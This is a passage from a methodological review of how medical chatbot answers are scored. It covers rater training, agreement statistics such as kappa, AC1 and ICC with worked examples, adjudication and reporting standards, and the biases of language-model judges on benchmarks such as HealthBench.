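After the workshop, six of the seven students agreed more with the experts, by between 0.8 and 7.8 percentage points. The seventh student's agreement fell slightly, from 69.9% to 69.0%, and Badawi and colleagues dropped this student from the panel. They report an average gain of 4.6 points for the other six. With the seventh included, the average gain is 3.8 points, from 73.6% to 77.4%. The smaller figure is the better estimate of the workshop's effect because the larger one excludes the student whose agreement fell. Both are uncertain, since the second set of answers may have been easier and there was no comparison group without a workshop. The gain also measures how far the students came to read the scheme as its authors do, which is useful only if that reading is sound.

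The paper reports each student's results for both calibration rounds, so readers can scrutinize them. It also reports the hours spent: 40 on preparing the manual and calibrating the experts, 15 on training the students, and 163 on the main scoring. The main phase produced 4,924 judgements of 4,100 answers. Most answers therefore had only one rater, which leaves the calibration rounds as the main evidence that the students scored alike.

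*NeuroSift for Task-Aware Quality Assurance of Multimedia Data* reports larger gains in agreement. Three experts judged the technical quality of videos for assessing Parkinson's disease remotely. They had no guidelines for the first 50 videos of each task, and detailed guidelines for a second set. For videos of finger tapping, all three experts agreed on 47.8% of the first set and 89.9% of the second, and weighted kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.89. The guidelines may not account for all of this gain, because the videos differed between the sets and the experts had more practice by the second. The gains may be larger than in the mental-health study in large part because the students there already had a written scheme in their first round, while these experts had no guidelines. It may also be easier to write clear rules for a badly framed video than for an answer that makes someone dependent.

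The most controlled evidence on rater training comes from clinical examinations, in which examiners score students as they treat real or simulated patients. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues reviewed 20 studies in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (2026) and found that training had inconsistent effects. The table shows five of the studies that had a comparison group, led by Newble, Weitz, Robertson, Watari and Yeates.

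| Study | Examiners | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newble, 1980 | 18 | None, 30 minutes or 2.5 hours, two months before rescoring | No significant gain in agreement |
| Weitz, 2014 | 21 | None or a 90-minute workshop, four days before scoring | No measurable gain in accuracy; trained examiners were stricter |
| Robertson, 2018 | Not given in the review | None or one training video, just before scoring | Higher agreement, but not significantly so |
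| Watari, 2023 | 36 | Rubric alone or two 90-minute discussions | Higher accuracy at once and a month later |
| Yeates, 2026 | 171 | None or 35 minutes with two example videos, just before scoring | No overall gain in accuracy; gains for borderline performances |

The 2026 trial, the largest of the five, covered 12 medical schools. Training made its examiners more accurate on borderline performances and brought the most extreme examiners closer to the rest. If raters of chatbot answers respond similarly, training would help little with obviously good answers and more with those near the line between safe and unsafe, so practice sets should include answers near that line. The comparison is limited because an examiner usually watches a performance once under time pressure, while a rater can reread an answer and look things up.

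Longer training did not reliably produce better results. Newble's examiners did not improve significantly after 2.5 hours of training, and Thampy and colleagues found no consistent relationship between duration and results. Reporting the hours of training is useful, but readers should not treat the number as a measure of quality.

Training can also raise or lower scores, even when it does not improve agreement. Besides Weitz's trial, another study in the review found that untrained examiners gave higher marks than trained ones. A chatbot's mean of 4.2 from untrained raters might therefore have been lower if they had been trained, which is another reason not to compare means between studies that prepared their raters differently.

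Training also may not keep scoring consistent throughout a long session. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, showed the same videos to some examiners early in their schedules and to others late. On a scale from 6 to 27, the videos averaged 19.9 when seen early and 18.6 when seen late. Repeating a few answers at different points in a chatbot study would reveal this drift, and giving each rater a different random order would stop it from favouring one model.

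### When the examples come from one model

Researchers may take their practice answers from whichever model they tested first. This can bias a comparison even if they leave those answers out of the analysis.

Suppose a study compares 100 answers from each of two models, and 20 of each model's answers are seriously flawed. Model A's flaws are mostly wrong doses, and Model B's are mostly omitted warnings. The raters practice only on Model A's answers, so they spend their discussion on doses and add a rule about them. In the main study, they catch 18 of Model A's flawed answers but only 12 of Model B's. The paper therefore reports serious flaws in 18% of Model A's answers and 12% of Model B's, although the true rate is 20% for both. The raters may agree closely throughout, so the agreement figures would not reveal the error.

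Examples can also shift raters' standards. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* describes two ways earlier texts influence later scores: a contrast effect, in which a good essay seems weaker after an excellent one, and an assimilation effect, in which the later score moves towards the earlier ones. Excellent practice answers from one model could therefore lower or raise the scores of the next model's answers, and it is hard to predict which.

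Yeates and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which contrast effects were moderate and made a 31% difference to pass-or-fail decisions about borderline trainees, but they found no such effect in their own examination. They suggest that detailed task instructions may be one reason. Their examiners had also practised scoring videos some months before. The result gives some hope that specific criteria protect against contrast effects, but a five-point scale for "overall quality" may not offer the same protection.

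Feedback during a study can create a similar imbalance. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six clinicians rated 90 conversations with three chatbots, after training and calibration. After every 30 conversations, the researchers measured agreement to detect drift and gave the clinicians general feedback. Few studies report this sensible precaution. But each set of 30 came from a single chatbot, so the clinicians had received more feedback when they rated the third chatbot than when they rated the first. The feedback may have had little effect, but mixing the chatbots within each set would have avoided the imbalance.

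Researchers can take equal numbers of practice answers from every source in the comparison, including any human authors, and cover good, borderline and dangerous answers from each. They can instead take all of them from a model outside the study, but raters may then get no practice with the kinds of mistakes the tested models make. Either way, the paper should list how many practice answers came from each source and what scores the researchers gave them.

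## Agreement between raters

Researchers train raters to score alike, and papers usually report how closely they agreed as a single number, which is easy to misread. Two physicians who give the same verdict on 90 of 100 answers can have a kappa of −0.05 or 0.80, depending on how often they give each verdict. Reliability figures also rise when researchers average several raters' scores and fall when the answers are similar in quality, even if the raters are equally careful.

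### The main statistics

*Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agreement from reliability, which papers often merge. Agreement is the degree to which scores are identical, while reliability is how well a measurement can tell the rated people or objects apart. If two raters give every answer a 4, they agree perfectly, but their scores can't separate good answers from bad ones.

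| Statistic | What it measures | Data it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | How often two raters gave the same rating | Any set of categories, but it ignores matches that happen by luck |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance, given how often each rater used each category | Two raters and categories such as yes/no; Fleiss' kappa covers more raters |
| Gwet's AC1 | Agreement beyond chance, with a different estimate of chance | Categories, especially when most ratings fall in one of them |
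| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | The share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers | Numerical scores and, by common practice, 1-to-5 ratings |

For ordered scales, researchers can use weighted kappa or AC2, the weighted version of AC1. Both give partial credit when ratings are close but not identical. With the common quadratic weights, two ratings one point apart on a five-point scale get 94% of the credit for an exact match.

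### Two tables with 90% agreement

Suppose two physicians judge whether each of 100 chatbot answers is safe to send to a patient. Here are two possible results, one lopsided and one even:

| | Lopsided | Even |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 90 | 45 |
| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Both say no | 0 | 45 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
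| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Both coefficients have the same form:

> (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Chance-corrected coefficients differ in how they estimate expected agreement, the share of matches that chance alone would produce. Kappa is calculated as if each physician gave verdicts at random but kept to the same overall proportions. In the lopsided table, each physician says yes to 95% of the answers. By chance, both would say yes 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time and both would say no 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so the expected agreement is 0.905. The observed agreement of 0.90 is slightly lower, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

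For yes/no ratings, the expected agreement in AC1 is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of yes verdicts. In the lopsided table, this is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89. In the even table, both methods give an expected agreement of 0.50, so both coefficients are 0.80.

Many researchers consider it a fault that kappa drops sharply when most ratings fall in one category. *Agreement between large language models, human reviewers, and authors* (Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) uses AC1 for checklist ratings because AC1 avoids this "prevalence paradox". *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues, 2026) uses AC1 for yes/no items and AC2 for graded ones, because on six items at least 85% of ratings fell in one category under some conditions.

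But AC1 can make raters look more reliable than they are. Suppose one physician marks all 100 answers as safe without reading them, and the other reads carefully and rejects five. AC1 is 0.95 because they agree on 95 answers, while kappa is exactly 0 because their ratings share no information about which answers are unsafe. A reader may want to know either how rarely the verdicts differ or whether the ratings share that information.

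In the lopsided table, the two physicians each rejected five answers, but never the same one. In the even table, both rejected 45 of the 55 answers that at least one of them rejected. Readers can calculate either coefficient from the four counts, but they cannot recover the counts from a coefficient. A paper should therefore print the table as well as the coefficient. For a five-point scale, the larger grid can go in an appendix.

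Kappa is undefined when two raters put all the answers in the same category, because expected agreement is then 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. This happened in *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, where two evaluators agreed on all 120 answers about whether the chatbot had recognised the problem. The study also reports that both evaluators independently identified the same single answer as containing a potentially harmful recommendation, which is more informative than a coefficient would be.

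### One rater or the average of several

An ICC can describe the scores of one typical rater or the average score of a panel. Papers often write these as ICC(2,1) and, for three raters, ICC(2,3). The average is more reliable because individual quirks partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula connects the two, where r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters averaged:

> reliability of the average = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

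*Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, a study of answers about diabetic kidney disease, reports reliability both for a single rater and for the average of five. For accuracy, these figures were 0.647 and 0.902, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. A paper that reported only 0.902 could lead readers to think that any one of the five raters would have been reliable alone.

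The difference matters more when raters agree less. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5.1 system that explains glucose sensor readings to people with diabetes. Six senior UK diabetes clinicians wrote answers to questions about 12 cases, and the system answered the same questions. The clinicians then scored the 288 answers, except their own, without being told the source.

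For clinical accuracy, the reliability was 0.087 for a single rater and 0.223 for the averaged ratings. With three raters, the formula gives 0.261 / 1.174 = 0.222, which matches apart from rounding. With six, it would give 0.36. The paper confirms that three clinicians scored each answer, for a total of 864 ratings. When a paper reports both reliabilities but not the number of raters per answer, readers can use the same formula to estimate it.

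The last column of the table below uses the formula to estimate how many raters per answer would bring the average to 0.80.

| Criterion | One rater (95% interval) | Average of three | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 0.087 (0.007–0.159) | 0.223 | 42 |
| Guideline adherence | 0.102 (0.023–0.181) | 0.254 | 36 |
| Clarity | 0.214 (0.140–0.292) | 0.449 | 15 |
| Personalization | 0.219 (0.141–0.290) | 0.457 | 15 |
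| Actionability | 0.324 (0.245–0.400) | 0.590 | 9 |
| Empathy | 0.324 (0.243–0.405) | 0.590 | 9 |

These numbers are rough, since the number of raters needed ranges from 22 to more than 500 across the interval for accuracy. But even at the low end, adding one or two colleagues would not have solved the problem.

An averaged reliability of 0.22 means that less than a quarter of the variation in the answers' accuracy scores reflects differences between the answers, so any one answer's score is almost uninformative. The comparison between the system and the clinicians is steadier, because errors on individual answers partly cancel out over 144 answers from each. The system scored 0.56 points higher than the clinicians for accuracy (interval 0.46 to 0.66). But averaging does not remove a preference that the whole panel shares.

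Guo and colleagues found a single-rater reliability for overall quality of 0.272 for all the answers pooled, but only 0.154 among the system's answers and 0.045 among the clinicians'. The raters apparently agreed more about which source was better than about which answers were better within each source. They also identified the source correctly in 81% of their ratings, so some of their agreement may reflect a shared reaction to a recognisable style.

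Reporting only the reliability of averaged ratings can make weak agreement between individual raters look acceptable. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, the study based on a mouth cancer guideline, describes an ICC of 0.737 for clarity, averaged over three reviewers, as good. The formula for averaged ratings converts this to 0.48 for one reviewer. In *CDTD-Agent*, 30 senior clinicians scored treatment recommendations for one patient with diabetes, and single-rater reliability ranged from 0.045 to 0.771 across eight criteria. Averaging over 30 raters would raise even the lowest of these values to 0.59.

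The figure for averaged scores is appropriate when a study analyses averages, and the single-rater figure when each answer has one rater. Neither fits perfectly if researchers combine scores another way, such as by taking the median.

ICCs also differ in whether they count a difference in strictness between raters as disagreement. Suppose one rater gives three answers a 3, a 4 and a 5, and another gives them a 2, a 3 and a 4. The raters never give the same answer the same score, but they rank the answers identically. An ICC for consistency is 1.00, while an ICC for absolute agreement is 0.67. Consistency may be enough to rank answers that all the raters have scored, but a claim that a chatbot averages 4.2 needs absolute agreement.

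Guo and colleagues used absolute agreement in a two-way model, which is designed for a fixed group of raters who all score every answer. The three raters in their study varied, and Guo and colleagues disclose treating them as interchangeable. This disclosure lets a statistician who might prefer another model see how agreement was calculated.

### What low agreement can mean

A low figure does not explain itself. The causes below can also occur together.

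| Possible cause | What a reader might see |
|---|---|
| Vague criterion | Comments show that raters understood the criterion differently |
| Poor training | One rater is consistently stricter, or agreement improves on new answers after practice |
| Little variation among answers | Percent agreement is high, but kappa or the ICC is low |
| Real clinical disagreement | Raters understand the criterion alike but follow different guidelines or accept different risks |

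In their limitations section, Guo and colleagues attribute the low agreement on accuracy to differences in expert judgement, but the criterion may also have contributed. They defined accuracy as correct interpretation of the glucose readings and correct use of numbers, yet each set of 12 questions included two about emotional concerns, where there may be few numbers to interpret. They also labelled only the end points of the scale, as "very poor" and "excellent".

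A lack of training may also explain the disagreement, since the methods section does not describe any practice scoring. The researchers sent raters clarifications about guideline adherence and actionability during the review. Reliability was among the lowest for guideline adherence and among the highest for actionability, so the clarifications alone cannot explain the pattern. Having raters practice until they agree also has risks, including that they may settle on a shared mistake.

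A reliability coefficient can be low because the answers vary little, which is the easiest cause to overlook. Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018) explain in *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* that the coefficient compares measurement error with the differences between the objects measured. If the error variance is 0.25 and the variance between answers is 1.00, the ICC is 1.00 / 1.25 = 0.80. If the variance between answers is only 0.05, the ICC falls to 0.05 / 0.30 = 0.17, even though the error variance is unchanged.

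This probably happened in a study of advice after childbirth. In *Beyond accuracy*, Zhao, Zhang and Liu (2026) had the same three experts, who had practised together, score answers from ChatGPT and DeepSeek to standard questions based on guidelines and to real questions from 120 women. Averaged reliability was 0.435 for correctness and 0.406 for safety on the standard questions, and 0.895 for both on the real ones.

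The experts are unlikely to have become so much better at judging. On the standard questions, every ChatGPT answer had a final correctness score of 4, and DeepSeek averaged 3.88. On the real questions, ChatGPT averaged 4.75 and DeepSeek 3.35, and this wide gap made it easier for the experts to agree. The tasks also differed in other ways, since the experts scored the real questions in groups of three, but the 0.435 probably doesn't show that the raters were careless.

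The diabetes study also shows signs of real clinical disagreement. Raters explained 23 of their safety flags in writing, and 15 of these comments concerned the National Health Service's body mass index rules on who qualifies for GLP-1 drugs, a group of diabetes and weight-loss medicines. Guo and colleagues note that clinicians trained in different health systems may reasonably differ on such points.

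Agreement on safety is often low, but not always. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a Nigerian study with four raters, Fleiss' kappa for answers written with GPT's help was 0.50 for safety and 0.71 for completeness. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, a study of bone stress injuries, also found the lowest agreement on harm and attributes it to individual clinical judgement. But kappa for safety was 0.854 in the kidney disease study, and the two evaluators in the third molar study agreed every time on whether an answer left out something critical to safety. The third molar paper cautions that its tightly constrained criteria contributed to the high agreement. A narrow question may also miss dangers that a broad one would catch.

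### Disagreement about what is acceptable

The choice of statistic can change how much raters appear to agree, as a recent grading tool shows. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026), 15 clinicians scored 250 outputs in four settings: health questions from Reddit, medical images and videos, pharmacy education, and letters between doctors. Three or four clinicians rated whether each output met ten criteria, choosing "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree", "strongly agree" or "not applicable" for each criterion.

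| Measure of agreement | Range across the four settings |
|---|---|
| Same choice among all five options | 30.8% to 53.4% |
| Same choice among agree, disagree and not applicable | 59.3% to 79.6% |
| AC2, leaving out "not applicable" | 0.49 to 0.80 |

Cornelisse and colleagues conclude that much of the variation was in the strength of the clinicians' opinions, not their direction. The rise from the first row to the second supports this. But in the setting with the least agreement, two clinicians still took opposite sides, or only one thought the criterion applied, in about four in ten comparisons. Such differences affect whether a hospital would accept an output.

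AC2 makes these differences look smaller. On a four-point scale, "disagree" and "agree" are adjacent, so quadratic weights count them as 89% agreement, even though the two clinicians reached opposite conclusions about whether an output is acceptable. AC2 also excludes "not applicable", which made up more than half of the ratings for two criteria in the doctors' letters. The paper reports all three measures, so readers can see what a single measure would obscure.

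Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring procedure. Raters using OMNI are instructed to picture an ideal expert output and compare the real one with it. Eight of the 15 clinicians were only "somewhat confident" that they could do this, and different clinicians may have pictured different ideals. Cornelisse and colleagues recommend practice and clear guidance to reduce avoidable differences while preserving legitimate ones, but they do not set a minimum level of agreement. All 15 clinicians were investigators on the study and had trained in Australia, so agreement might differ among other raters.

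### How researchers settle disagreements

Adjudication can decide a study's main result. In the lopsided table, the two physicians disagreed about ten answers and never both rejected one. If an answer counts as unsafe only when both reject it, the chatbot's failure rate is 0%. If one rejection is enough, the rate is 10%. If a third physician decides, it could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. When a paper mentions only "consensus", readers can't tell how much the failure rate depends on adjudication.

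The same applies to graded scores. The warfarin reply that received a 2 and two 5s has a mean of 4, a median of 5 and a lowest rating of 2. Zhao, Zhang and Liu used the median, which prevents one careless rater from distorting a score but also hides a low rating from a single rater who noticed a danger that the others missed.

As with practice rounds, papers should report the agreement between raters before they discuss their scores. For *Smartphone-Based 3D Surface Imaging for Breast Anthropometry, Symmetry Assessment, and Volumetry*, two reviewers scored published papers independently and calculated percent agreement before discussing their differences.

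Readers also need to know what the adjudicator could see. An adjudicator who knows that the original ratings were 2 and 4 may be tempted to choose 3, and one who knows which model wrote the answer is no longer masked. Adjudicators usually see only the answers that raters disagreed about, so they cannot catch mistakes that all the raters made. Having them also check a random sample of the answers that raters agreed on would help.

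### GRRAS and what to disclose

The Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) date from 2011. The *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021), based on the original article by Kottner, Audigé and colleagues, has 15 items. Under the checklist, authors should describe the raters' training and experience, state whether they worked independently, and explain how they chose the number of raters and rated objects. They should also report how many of each were actually included, give estimates with their statistical uncertainty, and provide detailed results where possible.

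Like other reporting guidelines, GRRAS does not measure study quality. *Inter‐Rater Reliability in Pre‐Anaesthetic Airway Assessment*, a plan for a systematic review, therefore adapts the GRRAS items before using them to judge studies' methods.

Authors can't report what they didn't collect, so they need to plan for these items early. Gerke and colleagues describe a student who asked for statistical help after three raters had assessed images and stained samples of arteries. Two of the raters had judged 2,625 stains, but these came from only five blood vessels in three patients. A chatbot study with thousands of ratings of answers to five questions would have a similar weakness. The third rater used a different technique and was available to read each image only once, so nobody could measure that rater's consistency. As far as Gerke and colleagues know, the student never reported the agreement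 analysis.

GRRAS leaves gaps for studies of medical chatbots. None of its items mentions adjudication or separate figures for each criterion. Authors might also think that naming "the ICC" is enough to describe their analysis. Pittelkow and colleagues, four of whom co-wrote the original guideline, are preparing a replacement called GRRAS-COSMIN. They plan to review criticisms of GRRAS and a decade of newer methods first.

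For a study in which people score a model's answers, a useful report of agreement would include:

- the coefficient and its version, including any weights and, for an ICC, whether it describes one rater or an average and whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement;
- a confidence interval;
- the share of answers that at least two raters scored, and how the researchers chose them. Agreement of 90% on 20 answers is compatible with a true rate of about 70% to 97%; on 200 answers, the range is about 85% to 93%;
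- a separate figure for each criterion and, where the study compares sources, for each source;
- the table of counts or, better, every rater's individual scores;
- agreement before any discussion or adjudication;
- the adjudication rule, who applied it, what they could see, and how many final scores it decided.

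## Language models used as raters

A model judge is a language model that scores another model's outputs. Other names for it are grader, evaluator and "LLM-as-a-judge". Researchers send it a prompt containing the question, the answer, the rubric and sometimes a reference answer. The judge returns a score, often with a short justification.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) prints one prompt for a model rater in full. The prompt gives the model the role of a medical expert, defines "correct", "incorrect" and "abstain", and includes three sample questions with scored answers. For the question of which blood group is the universal donor, "O negative" is correct and "O" is incorrect because it is too vague. Each request then adds a new question, a reference answer and five answers to score. The model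 can reply only with the permitted labels.

### What to disclose about a model judge

Readers need the same kinds of information about a model judge as about a physician.

| Human rater | Model judge | What a paper should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Version and settings | The exact model identifier, the dates of scoring, and settings such as temperature (how much the output varies at random) and reasoning effort |
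| Instructions | Prompt | The full text in its original language, including the rubric, any reference answer and the required output format |
| Training | Examples in the prompt | The examples and their scores, who gave those scores, which models wrote the answers, and whether the same answers appear in the test |
| Masking | What the prompt reveals | Whether it named the source of an answer, and whether the judge or a related model wrote any of the answers |
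| Agreement | Repeat consistency and comparison with people | How many scores changed between identical runs, and agreement with human raters for each criterion and each tested model |

A product name alone does not identify the exact model used as a judge. Philipp and colleagues requested one of their judges as "gemini-flash-latest", a label that the provider can attach to a newer model at any time. They also report the version behind the label, a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, and the date the run finished, March 13, 2026.

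A judge's consistency across repeated runs is easy to measure but, like agreement between people, does not show that the scores are right. Papers also need to state which judges they ran more than once. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) reports an average kappa of 0.90 between repeated runs. Its results section describes three runs of every judge, but its methods section mentions repeating only the best one.

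### Short answers in German

Philipp and colleagues tested judges on a simple task. Five models filled the single gap in each of 3,800 flashcards for German medical students, usually with a word or short term. Nine judges, including those five models, then marked all 19,000 answers. Ten physicians, all co-authors, worked from the same instructions as the judges, apart from the opening role description, and did not practise or discuss their ratings. All ten marked the answers to 200 flashcards. Two marked the answers to each of the other 3,600, and the tenth physician added ratings where those two left an answer unsettled.

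On the 200 shared questions, the average kappa between two physicians was 0.61. Philipp and colleagues compared the judges with the panel's majority rating, which is steadier than any one physician's, so 0.61 would be too low a benchmark. They therefore compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, which gave an average of 0.709. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.694 against the majority of all ten, with an interval from 0.62 to 0.75, and the other eight judges scored between 0.33 and 0.62. Gemini 3 Flash may therefore be about as good as a typical physician at this task, although the paper notes that overlapping intervals do not prove it.

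The median physician chose "abstain" on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, while the two model judges closest to the physicians never did. The instructions reserved the option for raters who lacked the expertise to judge, so a model with broad medical knowledge may have had less reason to use it. But if a judge never abstains, researchers can't tell from its verdicts where it is likely to be wrong, so they don't know which answers to send to a physician.

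### Long answers in Rwanda

Williams and colleagues tested judges on longer answers and found much weaker results. Rwandan community health workers wrote questions they might ask when caring for patients, and five models and local clinicians answered them. Six general practitioners from one district hospital, with three to five years of experience, worked in two groups and scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Two clinicians scored each answer independently. If their scores differed by more than one point, they discussed the difference with a supervising clinician.

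Five model judges scored the same answers. Their prompt contained the whole rubric, four examples of human scores and an instruction to ignore length. A judge counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

| Rater | Criteria with equivalent scores (of 11) | Compared with clinicians | Effect of length |
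|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4 | Mixed | 2.57 |
| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Harsher on 8 criteria | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | More lenient on 8 criteria | 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed | 1.98 |
| Clinicians | n/a | n/a | 1.20 |

The last column is an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of a higher score rose when an answer was one standard deviation longer, so 1 would mean no effect. Claude's scores were closest to the clinicians', but it favoured long answers far more than they did, despite the instruction. Some of this may be fair, because longer answers can be more complete. Still, a study that used Claude to compare a physician's brief reply with a chatbot's long one could give the chatbot an advantage that clinicians would not.

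Every judge failed on demographic bias, giving almost every answer full marks for avoiding it while the clinicians marked some answers down. The judges' agreement with the clinicians also depended on the language of the answers. When the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English, MedGemma's average distance from the clinicians' scores grew by 0.24 points and GPT-5's by 0.12, while GPT-OSS's shrank by 0.13. Checking a judge in English is therefore weak evidence about its scores in another language.

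These results come from older models and a deliberately simple prompt. Williams and colleagues expect that a prompt with Rwandan guidelines and worked explanations might narrow the gap. They also count two equivalent criteria for GPT-5 in their results but one in their discussion.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, gives the judge much narrower questions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares a Chinese benchmark with HealthBench, reports that HealthBench has a median of 11 criteria per conversation.

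Each criterion is worth a positive or negative number of points. In one conversation about insulin, shown in UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench*, a public version of the test, an answer earns five points if it explains why the patient needs the drug. The judge, GPT-4.1, decides only whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is then:

> points for all criteria met / total positive points available

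Suppose a physician wrote three criteria for replies to the patient who takes warfarin and asks about ibuprofen: 4 points for explaining what ibuprofen does, 10 for warning about bleeding, and −8 for recommending ibuprofen without that warning. The invented reply meets the first and third, so it scores (4 − 8) / 14, or about −0.29. As in the cirrhosis checklists, the criteria cover the important omission in advance, but a dangerous statement that no criterion covers would not lower the score.

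OpenAI checked GPT-4.1 against physicians on 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data as 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians, usually two for each combination of answer and criterion. GPT-4.1's macro F1, which averages separate scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts, was 0.709. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a judge that always chose "met" would agree with them that often but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, which was 55% to 75% of the time.

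A judge that passes this check can still give different scores from other judges. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project to train open medical models, used Gemma-4-31B as its HealthBench judge. On OpenAI's physician data, Gemma's macro F1 was 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians. Yet the HealthBench scores it gave differed considerably from those of other judges. The table shows scores for one model, gpt-oss-120b, at its low reasoning setting.

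| Judge | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, from OpenAI's own run | 53.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 |

The last two judges scored identical answers, so the 9.4-point gap comes entirely from the judge. OpenAI's run used different answers and scored only 57.6, even at the high reasoning setting. Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1 on the 34 general criteria but more lenient on the criteria written for single conversations. Those conversation-specific criteria make up most of the benchmark, and the physician check did not cover them. Because the difference between judges varies by type of criterion, no single correction can convert one judge's scores into another's, and a HealthBench score means little unless the paper names the judge.

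Criteria can also be wrong for a particular country. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) had physicians adapt 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, replacing details such as foreign emergency numbers and American blood-pressure stages. Verdicts on 17.7% of the altered criteria differed between the adapted version and one that had only been translated, compared with 7.3% from regrading alone. The ranking of 18 models changed little, so it would not have revealed the problem.

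OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, which tests models' answers to clinicians. OpenAI selected the benchmark's 525 cases from 15,079 conversations, according to *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system tested on it. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that the benchmark's scoring adjusts for length, which addresses one of the biases that Williams and colleagues found. In September 2026, OpenAI added a mental health benchmark, which it developed with more than 80 licensed experts, according to its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). *MDIA* points out a possible conflict of interest when a company that sells models also writes the test, and for HealthBench OpenAI supplied the judge as well.

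### When judges agree with one another

Oren and colleagues had models write case descriptions of people with post-traumatic stress disorder. The models received a detailed psychological profile for some cases and only demographic details for others. Two physicians trained to read such profiles scored 330 cases, as did three model judges. The table shows agreement on two quality items for the cases based only on demographics.

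| Item | Two experts | Three judges | All five raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Grounding | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.66 |

The judges agreed closely with one another, as did the experts, but agreement fell when the researchers pooled the two groups, because the judges and the experts had scored differently. A reader who saw only the judges' agreement of 0.99 could easily conclude that they had measured clarity well. One judge that scored the larger set of cases rated clarity slightly higher when the model had no map of how the patient's symptoms reinforced one another, but the experts preferred the cases written with the map.

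When raters marked which psychological links appeared in a text, the language model judges agreed with clinicians (0.67) at least as closely as two clinicians agreed with each other (0.63). But the judges did not always agree among themselves. The paper describes their agreement on the psychological components of the demographics-only cases as near the ceiling, but its table gives 0.25 for one component, unhelpful coping strategies.

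Model judges can agree and still be wrong because they may share biases, such as favoring long answers. Shared biases also limit the benefit of combining their verdicts. Suppose three judges each give the wrong verdict on 20% of answers. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on only 10.4%. If they all make the same errors, they agree on every answer, but the majority vote is still wrong on 20%.

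The other two studies found little benefit from combining judges. Philipp and colleagues searched for the best combination of up to seven judges and raised kappa from 0.694 to 0.695. Williams and colleagues' best weighted panel matched the clinicians on five criteria, one more than Claude alone.

### Judges and their own model family

In the German study, four of five judges accepted their own answers 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points more often than judges from other model families accepted the same answers. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, accepted its own answers 4.4 points less often. Judges also tended to favour answers from related models. Differences of this size could change which of two similar models ranks first.

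This comparison may overstate self-preference, because a judge that is lenient with all answers would also appear to favour its own. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of its own answers and outside judges accept 60% of them, a gap of 10 points. If the judge's acceptance rate for all other answers is also 7 points higher than the outside judges' rate, only 3 points of the gap are specific to its own answers. A study should report both gaps. Where physicians have scored the same answers, their scores are a better baseline than those of other judges. Philipp and colleagues have physician labels for nearly all their answers and plan to release the data, so others can run this check.

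Williams and colleagues found that model judges favored answers from their own model family less than clinicians favored human answers. The odds of a higher score for an answer from the judge's own family were 1.66 times as high for Gemini and 1.23 times for GPT-5, compared with 2.65 times for clinicians scoring human answers. The clinicians' figure presumably reflects a preference relative to what the statistical model predicted. It cannot mean that they gave human answers higher scores outright, because all five models outscored local clinicians on every criterion in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, the earlier paper that reports their scores. Claude has no figure because no Claude model wrote any of the answers.

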